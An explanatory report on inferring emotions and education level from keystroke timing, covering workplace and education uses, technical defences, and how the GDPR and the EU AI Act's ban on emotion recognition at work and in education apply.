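Employers have more reason to be interested in emotion than in education level, because they normally have their employees' CVs but no equivalent record of who is stressed or unhappy. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers can now build "dossiers" on workers and use them to punish people or try to predict their behaviour. Such a dossier could include keystroke timings, but it can also consist entirely of data on attendance, messages and completed tasks.

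### Typing checks in education

Schools and universities could use keystroke records for at least three purposes. Identity-checking software stores a sample of a student's typing at enrolment and compares it with the typing in a later test. Software that supervises online exams may record keystrokes alongside video and look for a change of typist or a forbidden shortcut. A teacher could also look at how an essay was written to investigate whether AI wrote it.

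Text that appears all at once was probably pasted. Retyping a chatbot's answer by hand is harder to detect, but the student may type steadily, with few deletions and few long pauses between sentences. Someone composing an essay usually stops to think and revise. But a student who types up a draft written on paper would leave much the same trace as one who copies from a chatbot, so the typing log alone can't show where the words came from.

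Identity checks and the more detailed authorship checks both analyse typing rhythm. Neither needs to infer emotion or education level, but both leave the institution with typing samples linked to named students, whose courses and grades it already knows. It could use those records as labels to train a model to infer academic level, which would be far easier than recruiting volunteers, as Tsimperidis and colleagues did. Training a model to infer emotion would be harder, because the institution would also need students to report how they felt while typing.

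### Evidence of rhythm analysis and inference

Outside research, the clearest established use of typing rhythm is checking identity. Companies may also use it to detect automated visitors. Senol and colleagues thought some sites might do this, so their program varied how long it held each key and how long it waited before pressing the next. Munir and colleagues note that Google's reCAPTCHA, which tries to tell people from bots, uses event listeners, but they don't say whether it measures typing rhythm.

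Munir and colleagues cite work by Atterer, Wnuk and Schmidt on software for testing websites, which described how a record of mouse movements and key presses could reveal that someone hesitated while filling in a form. The website's owner might use this to reword a confusing question. But hesitance was also one of the 15 emotional states that Epp and colleagues tried to recognise from typing, so a company could use the same measurement to test the form or to judge the person.

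Research keyboards such as TapSense and BiAffect have been used to record typing and infer emotion or mood from it, but with participants' consent and with self-reports or clinical ratings as training labels. A company that collected timings without people's knowledge would need another source of labels, perhaps the emotional tone of their messages, and its model would then learn to predict that tone.

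TikTok says in its policy that it infers people's interests, gender and age range to personalise content. It doesn't connect these inferences with typing, and they could easily come from the videos people watch. Nor does it mention emotion or education level in that clause. The policy has a separate clause on keystrokes, but the two together don't prove that TikTok profiles people by their typing.

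Patents on recognising workers' emotions are even weaker evidence. They show that a company wanted legal protection for a method, but companies patent many things they never build.

Web audits can't settle whether companies infer emotion or education level from typing. An auditor can observe what leaves a browser, but a company would probably run its model on its own servers, where the auditor can't see it. The audits by Munir, Senol and their colleagues don't report any such inference, but it may still take place. Better evidence would have to come from product documentation, a company's internal records or an inspection by a regulator.

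### Technical defences

The simplest defence is to stop the recording code from running. Munir and colleagues found that 84.6% of the scripts they caught sending typed text came from sources on the public lists that ad blockers use. A blocker with current lists should stop many of them, though it may also break useful parts of a page. It would not stop new trackers or any code the website's owner runs. Senol and colleagues found 41 tracking domains missing from all the popular lists they checked, and built a prototype browser add-on that detects attempts to read or send form entries.

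Krause recommends opening links inside apps in the phone's usual browser, where the app can't add its code. People can also write in a separate program and paste in the finished text, so the page has no typing rhythm to measure. But in an online course that checks for AI-written work, pasting might look suspicious.

Another approach is to let the page receive key presses but make their timing less exact. Suppose a browser rounded every time stamp to the nearest 100 ms. The word "the" from the first example would change as follows:

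| Timing | True value (ms) | After rounding (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time for t | 95 | 100 |
| Flight time from t to h | 45 | 0 |
| Dwell time for h | 90 | 100 |
| Flight time from h to e | 80 | 100 |
| Dwell time for e | 85 | 100 |

The three dwell times are now identical, so a short sample reveals much less. Over a long period, though, the averages survive. If key presses fall at random moments relative to the clock, a dwell time of *d* milliseconds, where *d* is less than 100, comes out as 100 with probability *d*/100 and as 0 otherwise. The average is

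100 × *d*/100 = *d*,

which is the true value. A key that the typist always held for 95 ms would be recorded as 100 ms in 95% of cases and as 0 in the rest. After ten presses, rounding would typically leave an error of about 7 ms in the average. After 400 presses, the error would be only about 1 ms.

Coarse clocks would therefore best protect brief entries, such as a login, and rare keys in longer texts. They would be much less effective against an app or employer that records someone for months. Lee and colleagues found that average dwell time differed by about 2 ms between low and high arousal. Rounding alone would not hide even that difference from someone with several thousand keystrokes from each state. The large natural variation in typing would be a bigger obstacle than the rounding.

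Random delays have the same weakness. If software holds back each press and release by a random time of up to 50 ms, a single dwell time will typically be wrong by about 20 ms. But the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so the average over 400 keystrokes will be wrong by only about 1 ms. The typist sees each character about 25 ms late. Longer delays would add more noise, but they would make typing feel sluggish, and the software would have to hold some keys back further to stop letters from appearing in the wrong order.

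A stricter method would release the characters at a fixed pace, which would hide the rhythm within a burst of typing. But at one character every 150 ms, the screen would fall behind fast typists. The fastest tenth of those studied by Dhakal and colleagues average 122 ms per character, so after 100 characters their text would be almost three seconds late. Slow typists would not see this delay, but the software would often run out of characters to release, and the gaps would reveal their pauses.

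All three timing defences can also interfere with uses of typing rhythm that people want. A bank that checks customers' typing might mistake a protected customer for an impostor. The defence must also act before the recording software receives the keystrokes. A browser that blurs its time stamps can protect people from scripts on a web page, but not from their phone's keyboard or from monitoring software an employer has installed on the computer.

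## Consent, harm and data protection law

Where technical defences fail, typists depend on the law to limit what others do with their data. The main law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU. Consent is the best-known legal basis for using data under the GDPR, but it suits typing analysis badly, and other parts of the regulation offer more protection.

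### Why consent protects typists poorly

People who send a message have agreed to have its text delivered, but not to have anyone analyse how long they held each key. Many don't know that such an analysis is possible. Even TikTok's privacy policy, which mentions typing rhythm, doesn't explain what the company might infer from it.

Typists also can't tell what they are revealing. Few people could say whether they had held a key for 95 ms or 115 ms, whereas a person on a video call knows roughly what the camera shows and can cover it. Typing patterns are hard to disguise for long because skilled typing is largely automatic.

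A company can also run stored logs through any model it later builds or buys, so an employee who accepts keystroke logging for security in 2026 can't know what the same log might reveal in 2030. Maulina and Charisma have already predicted gender from logs that another team published, and Khan and colleagues have extracted age and gender from models trained only to verify identity. People can withdraw consent, but that doesn't undo earlier uses, and a company may find it hard to remove one person's influence from a trained model.

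Workers and students can rarely refuse monitoring. An employee who objects may worry about seeming to have something to hide, and a student who rejects a typing check may be unable to sit the exam. Website visitors are freer to leave, but clicking "reject" may do little to stop data collection, as Senol and colleagues found in their audit of email leaks.

### Attitudes to monitoring and emotion inference

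The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, released survey results alongside its guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK: ICO releases guidance on employee monitoring*, 19% of those surveyed believed an employer had monitored them. That figure excludes people who were monitored without noticing. Of all those surveyed, 70% said they would find monitoring intrusive, and fewer than one in five would feel comfortable taking a new job if they knew they would be monitored.

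Those figures are about monitoring in general. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) examined emotion inference specifically, using written answers from 395 US adults about the benefits and risks of having an employer use it on them. About a third saw no benefit to themselves. Others thought it might improve their wellbeing or reduce bias, but the risks they described outweighed the benefits. Some expected to fake the right emotions for the software, and others said they would quit.

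The sample was only partly representative of the US population, and people's predictions about quitting are a poor guide to whether they would quit. Neither set of figures is specific to typing. People might mind typing analysis less than a camera, or they might mind it more because they would not notice it.

### Wrong inferences and correct ones

A wrong inference can lead to someone losing a job or getting a lower grade. A manager might pass over an employee whom the software has labelled unstable because a new keyboard changed how they typed. A teaching program might wrongly classify a student as having little education and give them easier work, which limits the grade they can earn. A student who learns of a wrong guess about their education can disprove it with a certificate, but it is much harder for someone to prove that they weren't angry on a particular day.

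A correct inference can also do harm by exposing something the person wanted to keep private. An employee may have good reasons not to tell a manager about depression or a bereavement. Someone who left school at 16 may never have told their colleagues. Corvite and colleagues argue that some harms of emotion inference at work would remain even if the systems were accurate and unbiased.

A more accurate model reduces the first harm but can increase the second. In the earlier example, 100 of a company's 1,000 workers are distressed. If a detector is right with probability *a* for distressed and other workers alike, it wrongly flags 900(1 − *a*) people and exposes the distress of 100*a*. At 75% accuracy, it wrongly flags 225 people and exposes 75. At 95%, it wrongly flags 45 and exposes 95. Promising a more accurate model therefore does not address complaints about privacy.

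Monitoring may also affect people even if the software never infers anything about them. According to the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, excessive monitoring is likely to intrude into workers' private lives and undermine their mental wellbeing. An employer that analyses typing to protect its staff from stress could therefore make them more stressed.

### The benefits and whether they need this much data

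The medical case for typing analysis is that it might give early warning of illness. A person with bipolar disorder may want to know that an episode is beginning, and the BiAffect studies found some links between typing and mood ratings. The evidence is still thin, but a patient could try it without giving any data to their employer or a social media company. They could install the keyboard themselves, have the phone calculate daily averages and share only those averages with a clinician they choose. WildKey, the Android research keyboard, already processes everyday typing on the phone in a similar way.

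Teaching software could offer a hint or an easier exercise when a student's typing suggests frustration, but it already records which answers were wrong, how many attempts the student made and how long each question took. These measurements are closer to what a teacher needs to know, and an "I'm stuck" button would let the student decide when to reveal a difficulty. A developer who also wants keystroke timings should first have to show that adding them improves learning more than using the simpler data alone.

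Fraud detection is the easiest use of keystroke timings to justify, because typing is better evidence of who someone is than of how they feel. To check whether the usual customer is logging in, a bank needs a stored profile and the timings from the login form, but not the customer's other typing or any estimate of their mood. The case is harder when a customer types haltingly because a scammer is giving them instructions over the phone. The bank could use the hesitation to trigger an on-screen warning, then delete the timings without recording any conclusion about the customer's state of mind.

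None of these uses gives an employer a good reason to keep complete keystroke logs, and none requires inferring education level, which an employer or university can find out by asking for a certificate.

### The GDPR applied to typing data

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. Keystroke timings linked to an employee's account clearly qualify. They still qualify without the employee's name if the company can connect them to the person through an account or device number. Conclusions drawn from the timings are personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning covers a label such as "stressed" or "graduate".

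Anyone who uses personal data needs a lawful basis. Consent is one, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent is usually invalid at work because of the imbalance of power between employers and staff. An employer could rely on it only if staff could refuse without losing anything, for example in a voluntary trial. A university would have to offer students who refused a typing check another way to sit the exam.

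A company would struggle to argue instead that the analysis is necessary for a contract, because an employee can do their job and be paid without anyone estimating their mood. It is more likely to rely on legitimate interests, which requires it to show that it has a real interest, that it needs the data to pursue it and that the person's rights don't outweigh it. Models that barely beat chance on new people, like those of Zhang and colleagues, can hardly be necessary for protecting staff. Public universities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so they would need a legal basis for the analysis in their public duties.

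In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that employers were very unlikely to have a legitimate interest in recording the keystrokes and mouse movements of people working from home. In the same year, Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use keylogger evidence against a web developer it had dismissed, because the employer had recorded everything the developer typed without any concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty. Both came before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, although the opinion took it into account.

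Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. Without fresh consent or a specific law, it must consider how closely the purposes are connected, what the person would expect and what the consequences might be. A university that recorded typing to confirm students' identity would find it hard to justify using the same records to estimate their stress. Together with the duty to delete data that is no longer needed, this rule is the main legal protection against the reuse of stored logs, but it only works if someone finds out about the new use.

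Transparency rules are meant to make that possible. A company must tell people why it collects their data and on what legal basis, and nobody could tell from a phrase like "technical information" that it analyses their mood. People can also ask for a copy of their data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers used this right to find out how the company's systems affected their work. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims by drivers and ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. A worker who suspected typing analysis could similarly request any scores as well as the raw log.

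An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk. Under EU guidelines, processing that meets two of nine criteria for high risk usually requires an assessment. Inferring emotions from employees' typing would meet at least four: it scores people, monitors them systematically, affects people in a weak position and uses new technology. If the organisation can't reduce the risk enough, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

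Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate things about a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. Estimating mood or education level from typing will normally count. The GDPR doesn't ban profiling, but it restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same might apply to a software company that sold employers a distress score.

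A human reviewer doesn't automatically solve the problem. In another case that Turki describes, four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention, because nobody had heard the drivers' side and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. A manager who saw only a distress score of 0.8 would have little basis for disagreeing with it.

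### When typing data is sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of sensitive data, including health data and biometric data used to identify people, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

The GDPR defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Typing rhythm can meet that definition. The ICO has told employers that keystroke monitoring involves behavioural biometric data if a worker can be identified from the distinctive way and rhythm in which they type. But Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. It therefore covers a company that uses detailed timings to check a login, but a company that uses the same timings only to guess a mood can argue that Article 9 doesn't apply. The AI Act's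 definition of biometric data is wider because it doesn't require identification.

Mood inference may still fall under Article 9 as health data, which includes any information that reveals a person's physical or mental health. An estimate of depression counts, and a record of stress over several months that an employer uses to predict burnout very probably does too. A guess that someone is bored this afternoon probably doesn't, but there is no precise boundary. The Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly, holding in 2022 that it can cover sensitive information deduced indirectly, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

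In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is true, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. An employer therefore couldn't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its depression detector is unreliable.

| Use of typing data | Sensitive under Article 9? |
|---|---|
| Confirming who is logging in | Yes, as biometric data |
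| Guessing that someone is bored or cheerful | Probably not |
| Tracking stress to predict burnout | Very probably, as health data |
| Estimating depression | Yes, as health data |
| Estimating education level | No |

The GDPR doesn't list education level as sensitive data, but its other rules still apply. To process health data, an employer would need one of the exceptions, and consent is as doubtful here as it is for ordinary data. The exception for occupational medicine requires a professional bound by secrecy, so it doesn't fit a dashboard for line managers.

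### The Budapest Bank decision

In the most relevant enforcement case, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) on 8 February 2022 for analysing customers' emotions from their voices when they phoned the bank. As of 2026, the law firm CMS lists this as the highest GDPR fine in Hungary.

The authority's summary, published as the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains how the system worked. (The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, brings together the EU's national authorities.) The bank recorded all customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state, then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back. The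 bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. It also used the results to rate the quality of its staff's work, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*.

The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data. The authority disagreed because each call had a unique number that could link it to the customer, as Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) explains. The bank had justified the analysis by its interest in keeping customers and working efficiently, but according to William Fry's *Hungarian Data Protection Authority issues largest fine to date to a bank*, it had not properly weighed this against customers' rights. It had told customers nothing about the analysis and gave them no technical means to object. Its impact assessment recorded a high risk but contained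 no effective measures to reduce it.

The authority relied on the ordinary rules about lawful basis, purpose, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. It did not classify the voice data as biometric, and it did not find that the bank had breached Article 9. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and to continue the remaining processing only if it complied with the GDPR.

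Most of this reasoning would apply to typing. A chat session or employee number connects a typing log to a person just as the call number did. A company that analysed customers' typing overnight and ranked them by anger would need to give the same notice, carry out the same balancing of interests and offer a working way to object, even if typing rhythm used for this purpose isn't biometric data under Article 9. The secrecy might count even more heavily against the company, because few people know that their typing rhythm can be analysed, whereas callers at least know that they are speaking to the bank.

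The decision is a limited precedent. It doesn't bind other countries' regulators, and the bank had broken so many rules that it is hard to know how the authority would treat a company that informed people properly and let them opt out. The case was also mainly about customers, who can change banks more easily than most employees can change jobs.

### The UK regulator's position

In October 2022, the ICO warned organisations about the risks of emotion analysis but did not ban it. Its examples included technology that tracks gaze, facial expressions, gait and heartbeat. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, called the market immature and said the technology might not work yet, "or indeed ever". He added that the ICO had not yet seen any emotion AI that satisfied data protection requirements. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that Bonner's doubt is still reasonable where typing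 is part of the data, even though AI has improved a great deal since 2022.

The ICO's guidance on monitoring workers applies to any kind of monitoring, including of people who work at home. According to ICO (2023), employers must have a clearly defined purpose and use the least intrusive means of achieving it. They must explain the monitoring in plain terms, keep only relevant information and give workers their data on request. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk, they must carry out an impact assessment. An employer that analysed typing to detect burnout would struggle to meet the "least intrusive" requirement, because it could survey its staff anonymously or look at their working hours instead.

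According to BCLP's *Watching employers watching their workers*, the ICO lists consent as a possible lawful basis but considers it unlikely to be appropriate at work because of the imbalance of power. According to the National Law Review, employers who use biometrics to identify staff should document their reasons and consider less intrusive alternatives. This would apply to a typing check at login. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed the rules on fully automated decisions but kept stricter limits for those that use sensitive data.

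### Pending amendments to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027. The institutions will then negotiate a final text, so the current rules still apply.

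An early draft of the GDPR amendments would have limited Article 9 protection for most kinds of sensitive data to information that directly reveals something sensitive. A company could then have argued that Article 9 did not cover depression inferred from typing. Of the changes considered, this one would have mattered most for mood inference. The Commission dropped it before the formal proposal, and the chair of the EDPB said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

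The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that a typing log might not count as personal for a company with no realistic way to identify the typist. That could have helped analytics companies that receive keystrokes under a code number instead of a name. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council has decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on replacing names with codes.

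A proposed exception for biometric data would cover identity checks but not inferring emotion. Under the Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), it would apply only when the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are under the person's sole control. A typing profile stored on a bank customer's own phone could qualify, but one that the bank can read on its servers could not. EU data protection authorities support the exception on that condition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

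Another exception would cover sensitive data that ends up in AI training data by accident. The May draft excludes cases where the developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose, so a company couldn't use this exception to train a depression detector. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the draft also excludes sensitive data that people enter as prompts.

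The proposed amendments could make it harder for workers to obtain their data. Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the amendments to four earlier workplace cases. They concluded that an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute rather than to protect their data. The Council's May draft is narrower on this point, because the employer would have to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as offering to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. But it also lists an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as abuse, which an employer facing a lawsuit might try to use. Workers can't observe typing data themselves, so a refused request could leave them with no evidence.

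The May draft would also relax a duty to inform people who probably know the details already, except in employment. It would make fully automated decisions easier to justify as necessary for a contract, since the company would no longer have to show that a human couldn't have made them.

The Council wants to keep the current rule that websites need consent to read information from people's devices, but add exceptions for purposes such as security and audience measurement. A site might use these exceptions to justify recording visitors' typing to detect bots or study how people fill in its forms. If it then used the same recordings to infer their emotions or education level, it would still need a lawful basis for that new purpose.

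## The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside those exceptions, an employer may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions from their typing, even if it meets every requirement of the GDPR. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists it after a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus.

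The article is a single sentence and doesn't mention typing. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains it in the most detail, and lists "key stroke (way of typing)" as an example of data that a system may not use to infer emotions at work or in education. The guidelines are not binding. National authorities will probably follow them in most cases, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

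### The four conditions

A system has to meet four conditions before the ban applies:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers people's emotions.
3. It does so in the area of the workplace or an educational institution.
4. It is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

The first condition covers both the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a stress dashboard to personnel departments, the company and its customers can be in breach. An employer that builds its own model from stored keystroke logs to infer emotions can also be in breach. An employer that only records keystrokes, perhaps to investigate data theft, is outside the ban because it does not infer emotions, although the GDPR limits what it may record.

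The ban applies even if an employer gets everyone's consent or a provider proves that its model is accurate.

The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Universities in the EU can still run experiments like the one by Silva and colleagues, even though the participants are often students.

### Why the EU banned it

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the law and help courts interpret it. Recital 44 gives two main reasons for this ban. The first is scientific doubt about emotion inference, whose main shortcomings the recital lists as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". The second is that employers have power over workers, and schools over students, so an intrusive system could easily lead to unfair treatment.

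The scientific criticism seems to come from research on faces. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation in Washington, cites a review of more than 1,000 studies that found the same three problems with inferring emotions from facial movements. All three also occur with typing. Lau found that stress changes typing differently in different people, which limits reliability. Specificity is poor because tiredness or a new keyboard can also change how someone types. The models of Zhang and colleagues generalised poorly, doing little better than chance on people who were not in the training data. In Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*, Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch data protection authority, makes a similar point about other signals, saying that a fast heartbeat is not always a sign of fear and a loud voice is not always a sign of anger.

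If a model could detect stress from typing without error, the scientific reason for the ban would no longer apply, but the argument about power would remain. EPIC argues that such systems harm privacy and autonomy however well they work, and Corvite and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about workplaces.

The main argument against a total ban is that an accurate system might identify someone close to a breakdown who would never ask for help. The EU could have allowed such systems with consent and forbidden employers to use the results against anyone. But that rule would be hard to enforce, because a manager who knows which employees are distressed can't easily ignore that knowledge when deciding whom to promote. On balance, the ban would still be justified for any system that reports individual employees' emotions to their employer, but it would be harder to justify for an accurate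 tool that showed its results only to the worker.

The scope of the ban also suggests that legislators cared more about the imbalance of power than about accuracy. A model that misreads employees will misread shoppers just as often, yet the ban doesn't cover shoppers. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, likewise treats this imbalance as the main reason for limiting the ban to work and education.

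Others wanted the EU to go further. In 2021 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for uses such as health and research. They also wanted to stop AI from recognising people's features, including keystrokes, in public places, according to ITPro's *EU privacy watchdogs call for facial recognition ban in public spaces*. EPIC has called for a ban on emotion recognition in all contexts, while Amnesty International (2025) and other groups have called for a ban wherever it puts human rights at stake.

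### Typing rhythm, text and biometric data

The European Commission interprets the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only systems that use biometric data, although the article doesn't mention such data. It relies on the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, an AI system that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Applying this definition makes the ban cover the same kinds of system as the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. Recital 44 supports this reading because it describes the dangers of systems that use biometric data. But a court that looked only at the article's wording could extend the ban to systems that infer emotions from text.

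The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission counts keystrokes as a behavioural characteristic, along with gait and voice, and refers to the timing and pressure of repeated movements. The ban therefore covers inferring emotions from how someone types, but not from the content of a written text.

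On the Commission's reading, an employer would not breach the ban by asking a chatbot which staff messages sound angry, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR. The words of a message may reveal anger much more clearly than the rhythm of its typing, and the employer has the same power over staff in both cases. Neither of the reasons in Recital 44 explains why the law should treat text more leniently than typing rhythm.

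The ban probably covers a tool that analyses both text and typing rhythm, because the Commission accepts that a system may combine several kinds of input and the definition sets no minimum share for the biometric part. The provider could remove the keystroke timings and continue to sell the text analysis, perhaps with little loss of accuracy.

### The dispute over the definition of biometric data

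The AI Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require that the data allow or confirm a person's unique identification. But under Recital 14, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition, so the requirement may still apply.

In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission treats the AI Act's definition of biometric data as separate from the GDPR's, which it says applies only under data protection rules. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), had earlier considered that the Act's definition must be interpreted in light of the GDPR's, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The AP took that view when it asked for public comments on the ban in October 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the Commission for apparently disregarding Recital 14, and points out that the GDPR's narrower definition would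 exclude systems whose data can't identify anyone.

The drafting history supports the Commission's reading. Its 2021 proposal included the GDPR's words about unique identification, and the legislators removed them, probably deliberately. Recital 14 also mentions that biometric data can be used to recognise emotions as well as to identify people.

The dispute may not matter for most typing analysis. A log of dwell and flight times for many keys is often enough to identify the typist, so it could qualify under either definition even if the company never uses it for that.

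The difference matters more when a system uses very little data. Suppose a program on an employee's laptop sends the employer only an hourly average typing speed and the number of backspaces, and an AI system uses them to estimate frustration. Hundreds of employees might have similar figures, so the provider could argue that the figures identify nobody and are not biometric data under the GDPR's definition. On the Commission's reading, they would still be biometric data, provided they result from technical processing of how the employee types. If the Court of Justice adopted the narrower definition, providers would have an incentive to reduce their data until it no longer identified anyone, though this would probably make their models less accurate.

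### Stress, fatigue, mood and intentions

On the European Commission's reading, an employer that uses AI to score its staff's stress from their typing breaches the ban. The Commission considers that the medical and safety exception doesn't permit general monitoring of stress levels at work, which implies that the ban covers such monitoring. Recital 18's examples of emotions include happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction but not stress, and a company might argue that stress is a physical state, like the pain and fatigue that the recital excludes. But the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret "emotions" broadly.

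Werner (2025), in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*, reports that some respondents to the Dutch consultation found the Commission's guidelines too vague and were unsure whether the ban covers systems that detect stress or fatigue from facial expressions.

Recital 18 of the EU AI Act explicitly excludes fatigue from emotion recognition. Its example is a system that detects fatigue in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents, but the exclusion isn't limited to that purpose. An employer could apparently use typing to detect fatigue in office workers without breaching this ban, though other laws may restrict it.

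Typing doesn't clearly separate fatigue from emotion. Lee and colleagues suggested that a longer dwell time might indicate tiredness, sadness or boredom. A provider could take a stress detector and rename its output "fatigue". An authority could check for this by looking at the training data. A model trained on people's reports of feeling stressed predicts those reports, even if the product labels its output "fatigue".

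The Act also separates observing behaviour from interpreting it. In the Commission's example, software that detects a smile is recognising an emotion only if it also concludes that the person is happy. By the same logic, a program may report that an employee is typing 20% more slowly than usual but may not label the employee unhappy. A manager who reads that report might well conclude that the employee is unhappy, and the ban doesn't cover the manager's own inference.

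Psychologists usually distinguish an emotion, a fairly brief reaction to something, from a mood, which lasts longer and may have no obvious cause. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act doesn't make this distinction and considers it unclear whether the ban covers mood detection. This matters for typing because studies such as those with the BiAffect keyboard track mood over weeks. The Commission's examples suggest that the ban does cover mood, since they include detecting burnout and depression at work, which both last far longer than an emotion. A company would also find it hard to persuade a court that the law protects an employee's brief sadness but not a prolonged low mood.

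Whether the ban covers intentions is more contentious. The definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission reads the ban as covering both, and so did the AP. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it more narrowly, arguing that neither the article nor Recital 44 mentions intentions. That is true of the article, but the recital refers to systems that infer "emotions or intentions" when it describes the risk of discrimination, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44*.

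Lau's research on insider threats shows where the two readings could lead to different results. A security system that looked for stress in employees' typing, as a sign that they might be stealing data, would infer an emotion and be banned on either reading. If the company instead trained a model to predict directly from typing who was likely to steal data, the model would infer an intention without labelling any emotion. The ban would cover that model on the Commission's reading but not on the narrower one. The same applies to a model that predicts from typing who is about to resign.

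The Future of Privacy Forum also considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function. The Commission's example of online exams suggests that it does. A university may use eye tracking to check whether students are looking at forbidden material, but not if the software also detects their anxiety. Similarly, exam software that verified a student's identity from their typing would be outside the ban unless it also scored their anxiety.

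### A simple rule instead of a model

The ban covers only AI systems, and some software is too simple to count as one. According to DataGuidance, the AP told companies to check first whether their software is an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate its output. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people.

A spreadsheet that labels everyone with an average dwell time above 108 ms as bored would probably not be an AI system if a manager chose that cutoff without analysing any data. A program that found the cutoff by training on labelled typing samples would be closer to machine learning and more likely to count. The European Commission has published separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system, but some doubt is bound to remain about very simple statistical models.

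A rule like this would be nearly useless. The gap in average dwell time that Lee and colleagues found between low and high arousal was only 2.1 ms, compared with a standard deviation of about 24 ms between students. If dwell times follow two bell curves with that spread, the best cutoff is halfway between the averages. It classifies people correctly with probability

Φ(2.1 / (2 × 24)) ≈ 0.52,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Guessing would be right half the time. The crudest systems are thus the most likely to escape the ban, although they would mislabel more people than a trained model. An employer that used one would have great difficulty defending it under the GDPR.

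### Workplaces and job applicants

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly. It includes homes, vehicles and virtual spaces where people work, and covers contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. It also includes recruitment, because applicants are in a weak position before they have the job. The Commission's examples mostly involve cameras and voices, but the same reasoning gives these results for AI that analyses typing:

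| Use | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| Scoring the stress of staff who work from home | Yes |
| Scoring applicants' nervousness during a written test | Yes |
| Tracking a new employee's mood during probation | Yes |
| Checking that the right employee is logged in | No, because it infers no emotion |
| Detecting a customer's anger in a support chat | No, because the customer is not at work there |

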